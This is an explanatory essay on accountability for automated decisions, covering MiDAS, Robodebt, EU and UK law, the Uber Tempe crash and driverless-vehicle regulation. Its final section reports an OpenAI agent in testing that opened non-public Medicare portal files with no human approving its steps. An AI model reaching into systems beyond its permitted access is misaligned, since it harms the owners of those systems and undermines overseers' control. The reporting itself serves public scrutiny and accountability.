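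By 2023 only four of the accused remained in the lawsuit, and the appeals court had evidence of what had happened to them. The court found in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that each had received notices naming the employer, the period and the finding, and could appeal at several levels. None lost any money until months or years later. The court ruled that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the claim because no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. It did not decide whether the procedure was unlawful.

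Grant Bauserman's case shows how little those levels of appeal could help. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested on time through its website. The agency forwarded his protest for a hearing, but the hearings office sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. In September it reviewed his submission, decided that he had been entitled to his benefits, and returned the money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed his deadline and later told the agency that he had never received its letters.

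### Error rates with and without staff

The 93% error rate usually quoted for MiDAS, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, comes from the first round of the state's own review. That round covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The completed review gave a lower figure. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that software alone had decided, and 44% of the 22,589 in which the software had started the case and then referred it to an investigator.

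Some people still owed money after these reversals. According to the agency, most of the reversals concerned people who had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. The software had often correctly detected an overpayment but wrongly labelled it fraud, which is a serious mistake when fraud multiplies the debt by five.

The gap between 85% and 44% overstates how much investigators helped if the software referred the cases with better evidence, or those where the claimant had answered. If the software referred the harder cases, investigators helped more than the gap shows.

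Most of the errors in cases with staff involvement came from a bad rule about evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) broke down the reversals in these cases partway through the second round, when the state had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 reviewed so far. In 72% of these reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. All the other reasons together account for only about 1,900 reversals, or 13% of the cases reviewed. A clerk applying the same rule to the same averaged wages would reach the same conclusion as the software, but an official could have corrected the rule once for everyone.

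Another 15% of the reversals happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. A person can prevent this kind of mistake by phoning the claimant, which takes no great skill.

### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian government made the same error with averages on a larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019, a scheme later known as Robodebt compared the fortnightly income that benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. Recipients had to explain any mismatch, often with payslips several years old. If they could not, the scheme spread their annual income evenly over the fortnights and billed them for the benefits they would not have received on that average. Casual workers, students and anyone who had worked for part of the year were likely to be billed for debts they did not owe.

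Under the earlier procedure, staff had usually asked employers for the missing details. Robodebt removed most of the staff from the process and left recipients to supply the details, which reversed the burden of proof. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned against this use of averages before the scheme started, but officials and ministers went ahead and later kept it going despite complaints and adverse tribunal decisions. For automated decisions, it recommended a clear route to review, an explanation in plain language, and publication of the rules the software applies so that independent experts can check them, but it did not recommend that a human make every decision.

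### The rights that failed

Lawyers in both countries could base their complaints on four familiar rights, without mentioning computers. The table sets out how claimants say the Michigan agency failed to protect each right, and how the agency could have protected it while still letting software make the first decision.

| Right | What went wrong | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Questionnaires went to online accounts that many people no longer used | Write to a checked address, and never treat silence as an answer |
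| Reasons | The questionnaire did not name the suspected false statement | Give the week, the amount and the record it came from |
| Evidence | The software took a quarterly average as proof | Require weekly wage records before any accusation |
| Appeal | Many people heard too late, and the agency took Bauserman's refund during his protest | Start the 30 days on receipt, and collect nothing until the appeal ends |

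Adding staff did not automatically fix these problems. In August 2015, the agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases and said employees would double-check the software's findings. FOX 17 (2016) reported the following April that state auditors still wanted the agency to explain better to people why it had accused them.

Remedies for people who had already lost money came slowly. In January 2017 the state moved the agency's director to "special projects", and that August it said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could sue the state for damages when it violated their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy existed. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement, more than eight years after Bauserman sued.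 Because of a filing deadline, the settlement could include only people whose money the agency had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, about 17 months after MiDAS began running (State of Michigan, 2022).

### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

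Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the bank would have to explain the score, and it did not know how the score worked. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person has never invoked it.

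A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company in Austria that had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

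This second right would have done more for Michigan's claimants than the first, because a clerk can confirm a finding without telling the claimant what it is based on. If she learns that the agency recorded $500 in earnings for a week in which she earned nothing, she can see the mistake at once and knows which payslip will prove it.

The law in Europe is nevertheless moving towards allowing more automation. In February 2026, the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the GDPR, which the country had kept after leaving the EU. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone in most circumstances, and the old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions using sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest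 it. The Act also counts a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful" human involvement, which makes it harder for organisations to pass off a rubber-stamped decision as a human one.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, as part of its digital omnibus package. Article 22 would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and the contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the same decision. At present, a company may struggle to argue that automation is "necessary" when a clerk could do the work. People would keep the right to ask for a human afterwards. Both reforms therefore shift human involvement from the decision to the appeal, so how much people lose depends on how good the appeal is.

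### Dismissals by software

The EU is going the other way for people who get work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, including those who are genuinely self-employed. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". Consent or contractual necessity cannot override this. The worker must get written reasons, can ask for a review, and should have an answer within two weeks. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

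The directive also requires that the staff who oversee a platform's systems have the competence, training and authority to override them, and it bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. An employee who often reinstates couriers therefore has some protection if her manager presses her to agree with the software more often. Few other rules about human oversight address this kind of pressure.

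California's new law is weaker. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a human must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the employee in writing that it used the system and whom to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data about her. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds from the file that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the result.

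California's No Robo Bosses Act, as quoted by National Law Review, lets the human reviewer corroborate the software's result with the same data the software used. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reports a stricter rule, that the reviewer must bring evidence of her own. Rereading the same data might work for timecards, where a person may notice a pattern that the software missed. But the investigators in Michigan could have "corroborated" thousands of false accusations by looking again at the quarterly wages. The law also doesn't define "primarily relies", so employers and courts will have to work out how much reliance on software that means.

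Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (quoted in Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*). That bill would have covered hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, and would have applied to independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Many app-based drivers are contractors, so the California law that was enacted may not protect the workers for whom the European directive was written.

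### Whether there should be a right to a human decision

In *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI*, Bhorat (2023) proposes a qualified right to be free from automation that goes beyond correcting errors. It should protect people's ability to work, to know where the things they consume come from, and to make their own decisions. He worries that people who hand moral and political decisions to machines will get worse at making them. He wants human alternatives, ways to opt out, and more support for communities that use less technology, because these communities suffer most when a system fails.

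The third ability does not quite support the right he derives from it. When a clerk decides whether a claimant committed fraud, the claimant is subject to someone else's decision, as she would be with software. Deciding such cases may preserve the clerk's practical judgement, and society may be better off with officials who have it, but then the right belongs more to the clerk or the public than to the accused. Bhorat's concern about unequal access to technology seems a better basis, because a person who cannot use the website needs somebody to talk to, whoever makes the decision.

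The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible grounds for such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found that none supports it in general. He argues that people are not reliably more accurate than machines. Outsiders cannot inspect how officials decide either, and the reasons officials write down may not be their actual ones. A claimant can also take part in a proceeding and be treated as an individual without a human making the final decision. He thinks a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, would better address most of the legitimate worries about due process, privacy and discrimination.

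A system is calibrated in the statistical sense if, among people it rates as 80% likely to have committed fraud, about 80% did. MiDAS treated its findings as certain and would have failed this test. Huq's proposal would also have helped people who never complained, because a court could order the agency to fix or abandon the system for everyone. But calibration is measured across a group, so even in a calibrated system about 20% of the people with that rating are innocent, and each of them needs a way to prove it. Huq's right would be of little use to them without reasons for the decision and a way to appeal.

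Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that people should sometimes have a right to demand automation, and institutions a duty to provide it, when it does better than people. She objects that lawmakers apply a double standard when they examine the failures of machines without asking how people perform. She wants them to compare the two on accuracy, access, opacity, the detection of failures, the prospects for improvement and liability. She thinks a rule that a human must have the final word in high-stakes cases may simply confirm irrational fears. She accepts that job losses from automation are real but wants governments to deal with them separately, through taxation, retraining and social welfare.

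Her examples vary in strength. She says risk scores such as COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, reduce racial bias overall, but this is heavily disputed. A much better example, which she takes from the law professor Colleen Chien, is the clearing of criminal records. Many Americans are legally entitled to have an old record cleared but never apply because the process is burdensome. If the state's software finds these people and clears their records without an application, they get what the law already entitled them to. Requiring a clerk to approve each case would mostly delay this.

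Here the automated decision gives people something. If the software wrongly clears a record, the public may suffer some harm, but the person whose record it is has no reason to complain. When software takes something away or accuses someone, an error harms a person who may not know how to object. A right to a human decision therefore makes more sense for refusals, penalties and dismissals than for approvals, and an agency could automate the approvals and send the rest to staff. MiDAS would have failed Lobel's own comparison, because the cases with investigators were reversed much less often.

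Lobel also doubts that people should always have a right to know that a machine made a decision, because the disclosure may only make them distrust it. The Michigan case partly supports her on this point. A claimant would have found it much less useful to know that a computer had accused her than to know that the agency had averaged her wages. But if thousands of people had learned that the same program had accused them, they would have had good reason to compare their cases.

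Ben Green's objection to human oversight applies even when the algorithms are bad. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Like the doctors in the imaging experiments, they trust the software too much or too little. Such policies also make faulty systems look respectable and give agencies someone to blame when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review the justification and the evidence before the agency goes ahead.

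MiDAS illustrates his worry. If reversals count as errors, the software was wrong 85% of the time, so almost any reviewer would have improved its results. A clerk who decided by coin toss which findings to overturn would, on average, have corrected 42.5 wrong findings in every hundred and overturned 7.5 correct ones. Her review would have looked very useful in a study, even though the agency's real mistake was to run the system at all.

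Defenders of human review can reply that Green has shown how badly agencies design it, and that many appeals are badly designed too. Spatola takes roughly this position in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026). He agrees that review can become "procedural theater". In his own research, people who received direct answers from AI came to rely on it more, and later missed even obvious errors. Explanations do not necessarily help, because busy officials read them only if that is easier than doing the work themselves. But he concludes that agencies should design review to support human judgement. They should give reviewers enough time, test whether they still catch errors after months of use, and make sure they can override the system in practice.

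Spatola and Green both want an agency to have evidence that its human reviewers are effective, but they differ on what should happen when it has none. Green would not let the agency use the reviewers to justify the system, while someone who trusts human review more might keep both the system and the reviewers and try to improve them. For accusations of fraud, Green's default seems better, because the people accused would otherwise be harmed by any mistakes made while the agency tried to improve.

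### What a human decision adds to a good appeal

If an agency fixed everything in the table, claimants would get proper notice, specific reasons and a hearing before a person, and would pay nothing in the meantime. Why should a human also make the first decision?

Most people do not appeal. In Michigan, 4,955 fraud cases were resolved on appeal, while nobody appealed the other 62,784. The state later reversed about 44,000 of the cases that nobody had appealed. Better notice would have led to more appeals, perhaps many more, but some people would still be too ill, frightened or busy to respond, or would assume that the government must be right. Having a person check each accusation before it is sent protects them too, provided that the person considers more information than the software used.

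A second answer is that records can't settle some questions. Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS inferred it from a ticked box or a failure to reply. An official can ask the claimant how she understood the form, and may learn that her employer told her to fill it in that way. An appeal judge can ask too, but only after the agency has called her a fraud. It is hard to see how software could reliably establish intent from any record in such cases, though a conversational AI system could at least ask better questions than a list with eight options.

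Officials who see many cases may also notice that a rule is wrong and object to it, which software that applies the rule will not do. Appeals can reveal bad rules too, if someone collects the results, but each judge sees only the cases that people bring. In Australia, a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned her department's leadership in 2017 that the Robodebt scheme was charging people money they did not owe. The department continued the scheme, but her warning later helped the Royal Commission establish what senior officials could have known.

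Finally, people are slow, which limits how many accusations an agency can make. Before Robodebt, the Australian department looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and under the scheme it looked into about that many a week. An agency that needs a clerk for every accusation has to choose its cases, and will probably start with those that have the best evidence. A legal limit on the number of automated accusations could have a similar effect, though a government that wants more revenue could raise the limit more easily than hire thousands of clerks.

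All this costs less than it might seem. Michigan's $20 million settlement comes to about $320 for each of the 62,784 findings the state re-examined, enough to pay for several hours of a clerk's time. The clerk could have used that time well by telephoning the claimant or asking the employer for weekly wages, whereas confirming the average would have achieved little.

For smaller decisions, a good appeal is probably enough. The Austrian customer wanted a phone contract for ten euros a month. If the company had told her straight away which data had counted against her, and corrected them when she showed they were wrong, she would have had little reason to care whether an employee had looked at her application first. She would have had more reason to care if every phone company bought the same score, because she would have had nowhere else to go while she waited for the correction.

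## Driverless vehicles: who answers for the machine

A person hit by a driverless car needs an explanation, compensation, and some assurance that the car will not hit someone else. When a person is driving, legal responsibility starts with the driver. Once software takes over, a government can keep a person in the vehicle and hold that person responsible, or allow the driver's seat to be empty and make a named organisation responsible instead. A fatal crash in Arizona shows how the first option can go wrong.

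### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez sat alone in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning legal fault. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

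| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object again, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
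| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Begins to slow gently and sounds an alert | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a stationary object, or as traffic moving along the next lane, while she walked into the car's path.

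Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when it began. If the software then calculated that the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent a collision, it slowed the car only gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

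When the delay began, the car was doing 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 *g* on that road, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At that rate its stopping distance was

19.3² / (2 × 0.92 × 9.8) ≈ 21 metres

Brakes take a moment to bite, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly than the actual 39 mph.

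Vasquez had spent long stretches of the trip looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the show and was reading messages on a work phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

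The NTSB also listed failings by Uber that contributed to the crash. The company had no adequate way of assessing risks or of dealing with *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Managers rarely checked the recordings from the camera that filmed the operators. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two operators to one, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for overseeing the tests too loosely, and noted that Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk and had drugs in her blood that can impair judgement.

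### The moral crumple zone

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a financial settlement with some of Herzberg's relatives within two weeks of the crash, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

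*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. In a complex automated system, a person with limited control may absorb the moral and legal blame. Whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted in a summary by EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers who work in industry). In an Observer column on his blog Memex, John Naughton applies the term to Uber's safety driver, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447. The term would also fit the captain of the *John McCain*, whom the Navy charged with homicide in a case involving a badly designed steering display.

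Vasquez is a less sympathetic example than the captain, because she had a working brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road. But Bainbridge had warned that people cannot stay attentive through a long, uneventful watch, and Uber had given Vasquez that kind of watch. She was alone, on her second lap of the same route, monitoring a system that usually needed no help. She deserved some of the blame, but it is hard to see why the people who removed the second operator and left the recordings unwatched deserved none. Threatening them with prosecution would also have done more good than threatening her, because they could have changed the working conditions of every operator.

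Keeping a person in the vehicle gave the public someone to hold responsible, but it also made it easier to blame that person without asking whether anyone else was responsible.

### The British scheme

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers Great Britain, tries to prevent this by distinguishing cars that need watching from those that do not. It follows a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. Under the Act, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without someone monitoring it, ready to step in immediately. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

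Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company is responsible for how the vehicle drives while it is authorised. It must show that it is of good repute, has enough money and is competent. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the regulator can fine the company, suspend the authorisation, or order the company to fix the problem or compensate people.

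Some vehicles will drive themselves for only part of a journey, for example on motorways. The person who could take the wheel is the *user-in-charge*, who must be fit and licensed to drive. While the software is driving, she is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, including speeding or running a red light. She is still responsible for duties that do not depend on driving, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts.

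If she has to take over, the software issues a *transition demand*, a warning that she must take control within a set period. She must be able to notice the demand and have enough time to respond, and if she does not respond, the car must cope safely, for instance by stopping. Her immunity ends when the period does. The Act leaves the length of the period to be settled for each type of vehicle. A United Nations standard for automated lane-keeping gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop itself, whereas Vasquez heard an alert a fifth of a second before the impact. Even with a longer warning, a user-in-charge who seldom drives may lose skill, just as airline pilots do.

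Taxis and lorries may have nobody on board who could drive. The Act requires a licensed operator to oversee such vehicles and deal with breakdowns and emergencies. The operator may be a different company from the developer.

The Act also requires companies to supply safety information. Giving false information or withholding it can be a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured. After a crash, inspectors created by the Act can enter premises, seize evidence and demand answers to find out why it happened. They investigate to reduce future risk and do not establish blame or liability, which should make engineers more willing to talk. Victims do not have to wait for an investigation or prosecution, because under a 2018 law the vehicle's insurer compensates them and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

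The Act would not have protected Vasquez. Her job was to monitor a test car and intervene, so the car was not driving itself under the Act's definition. British trials with a safety driver still rely on that driver. The immunity starts only when a regulator accepts that nobody needs to watch the car. This seems the right point to start it, but it leaves the driver responsible during the most dangerous stage, when the software is still unreliable.

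Most of the scheme is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. In December 2025 it was still asking for evidence on how to write the detailed rules. However well the law is drafted, the regulator may not have enough engineers to challenge what a company tells it.

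### Citing a car with no driver

California let companies run driverless taxis before it decided how police should deal with them. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped an empty taxi run by Waymo, Google's sister company, for making an illegal U-turn. The department said its citation books had no box for a robot, and the officers had no driver to ticket.

From July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, a California law that Governor Newsom signed in 2024, lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which has to pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The notice is weaker than a ticket in that it carries no automatic fine. But the DMV can see when hundreds of cars make the same illegal turn and can restrict the company's permit until it corrects the software, whereas a ticket only punishes one driver for one turn.

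The power to withdraw a permit has already mattered more than any fine. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise's chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and General Motors stopped funding its taxis. Nobody was in the car to blame, and Cruise faced far heavier consequences than Uber had for a death. California could act because Cruise needed its permission to operate and because there was video of the dragging. The absence of a driver does not by itself guarantee either.

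### Proposals to require a human operator

California's legislature has nevertheless twice passed bills to require a trained human safety operator in autonomous trucks and other autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Newsom vetoed both Assembly Bill 316 (2023) and Assembly Bill 2286 (2024). The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, supported the bills for reasons of safety and jobs.

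Newsom treated these two grounds separately in his 2023 veto message. He wrote that existing law already gave regulators enough authority over safety, and he directed the state's labour agency to work on ways to reduce the effect on employment. Boston city councillors combined the two grounds in an ordinance they proposed in 2025. It called for a study of driverless vehicles, including their effect on work, and would have required a human safety operator in any that the city allowed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed in January 2026 to let driverless taxis operate commercially outside New York City, but withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature.

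If a mandate is meant to improve safety, the test is whether the vehicle crashes less with an operator than without one. An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg, so a mandate may well pass this test while the software is immature, especially with two people in the car and someone checking that they stay alert. As the software improves, the operator has less to do, pays less attention and gets less practice. A mandate based on safety should therefore have an end date or a standard that a company can meet to have it lifted. AB 316 partly provided for this by calling for a later DMV report on safety and jobs.

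If the mandate is meant to protect jobs, better software strengthens the case for it, since more drivers stand to lose their work. But the operator costs the haulier about as much as a driver, so the rule removes most of the financial reason to automate and works largely as a ban. Some drivers would keep their wages but do a duller job in which they are the first suspect after a crash. A society might still choose this, but it should compare it with paying displaced drivers directly, as dockworkers' unions have sometimes negotiated for their own members. Calling the rule a safety measure makes that comparison harder, because anyone who proposes compensating drivers instead seems to be putting a price on lives.

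A person in the cab can also secure a load, set out warning triangles or help an injured passenger. Companies sometimes want someone there for their own reasons. In spring 2025, Aurora began running trucks between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked it to, though Aurora maintained that its system did not need one.

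### What the crash records show

The best evidence on driverless services comes from Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a driver with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death (plausible range 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, the reduction in serious crashes was about 90%.

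Waymo employs the researchers, although their paper was peer-reviewed and the company publishes much of the underlying data. The human crash rate used for comparison is also an estimate, because people do not report every minor crash and the researchers had to adjust for where and how Waymo drives. But these problems would have to be very large to reverse the result for injuries.

Deaths are harder to judge because they are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out how far a fleet must drive without a single death to show that it is safer than people. If the human rate is *r* deaths per mile, the number of miles needed for 95% confidence is approximately

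*N* = 3 / *r*

At the rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this comes to 275 million miles. Any death raises the requirement, even one the software could not have prevented. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car.

Averages can also hide a particular fault. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis in Austin repeatedly passed school buses stopped to let children on or off. A human driver who does this endangers the children at one stop, but a software error can recur throughout the fleet. One correction can also remove the error from every vehicle if it works, but the Austin school district reported further violations after Waymo first tried to fix the problem.

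Waymo's results provide little evidence about other companies or about heavy trucks at motorway speed. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor it, and has asked the federal regulator to keep its descriptions of crashes confidential. On this evidence, the safety case for putting an operator in the vehicle is weak for Waymo's taxis but still reasonable for a newcomer with no public record.

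### The responsibility gap

A safer fleet will still occasionally kill people, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can properly be held responsible when it does. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the premise that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough to predict its behaviour and have some control over it. With a conventional machine, either the maker or the operator usually meets this condition. But a machine that keeps learning may act on rules that nobody wrote or could have foreseen. Neither the maker nor the operator then controls it, and the machine itself can't properly be blamed. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do.

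In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) drew a stricter conclusion about weapons that choose their own targets. The programmers may have warned of the risks, and they built the weapon to make its own choices. The commander who sends it does not pick the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that fighting a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, so using such weapons would be wrong.

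The usual reply is that the law can assign liability even if nobody foresaw the mistake. Employers already pay for injuries that their employees cause at work, and owners may have to pay when an animal they keep hurts someone. The British Act similarly requires a company to accept responsibility before it puts its cars on the road. If a car crashes, the company has to explain why, correct the software and bear the penalty, which is most of what accountability requires.

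The Tempe crash also suggests that the responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias feared. Nobody could have predicted that the software would classify Herzberg as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. But Uber knew that it would make some serious mistakes, which was why it paid an operator to sit in the car. A company that expects errors and guards against them badly is at fault in the ordinary sense. A real gap would exist only if a harmful error remained after everyone had taken reasonable care.

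In such a case, even if someone were legally liable, nobody would deserve blame. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, worries that people who want to see someone punished will then settle on an unsuitable target, which is how a moral crumple zone comes about. On the roads, the lack of a culprit seems tolerable. People already accept that nobody is to blame when a healthy driver has a sudden heart attack and hits a pedestrian, as long as the victim's family is compensated. Sparrow's argument is stronger in war, where the killing is deliberate and those who order it may prefer that nobody answer for it.

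### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

The reply that law can assign responsibility holds only if someone has passed such a law. In June 2026, OpenAI was internally testing an AI agent on a task about medical spending when the agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. No person was approving its steps. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

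| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June (18 June in some accounts) | The agent opens the files; neither OpenAI nor the government notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing past runs of its agents |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
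| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies hear of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The government heard nothing for 83 days. OpenAI apparently did not know for up to 54 of those days, but it then took at least 29 more to email the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. After receiving the email,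 the government took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office.

The harm was small. OpenAI said the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no sign the agent had seen patients' records. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Albanese was angrier about the delay but also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the intrusion, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

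OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered for the company at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear. Kwon apologised, said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, and promised a review of its agents' testing back to November 2025. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at rival Anthropic, told the same hearing that his company would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner".

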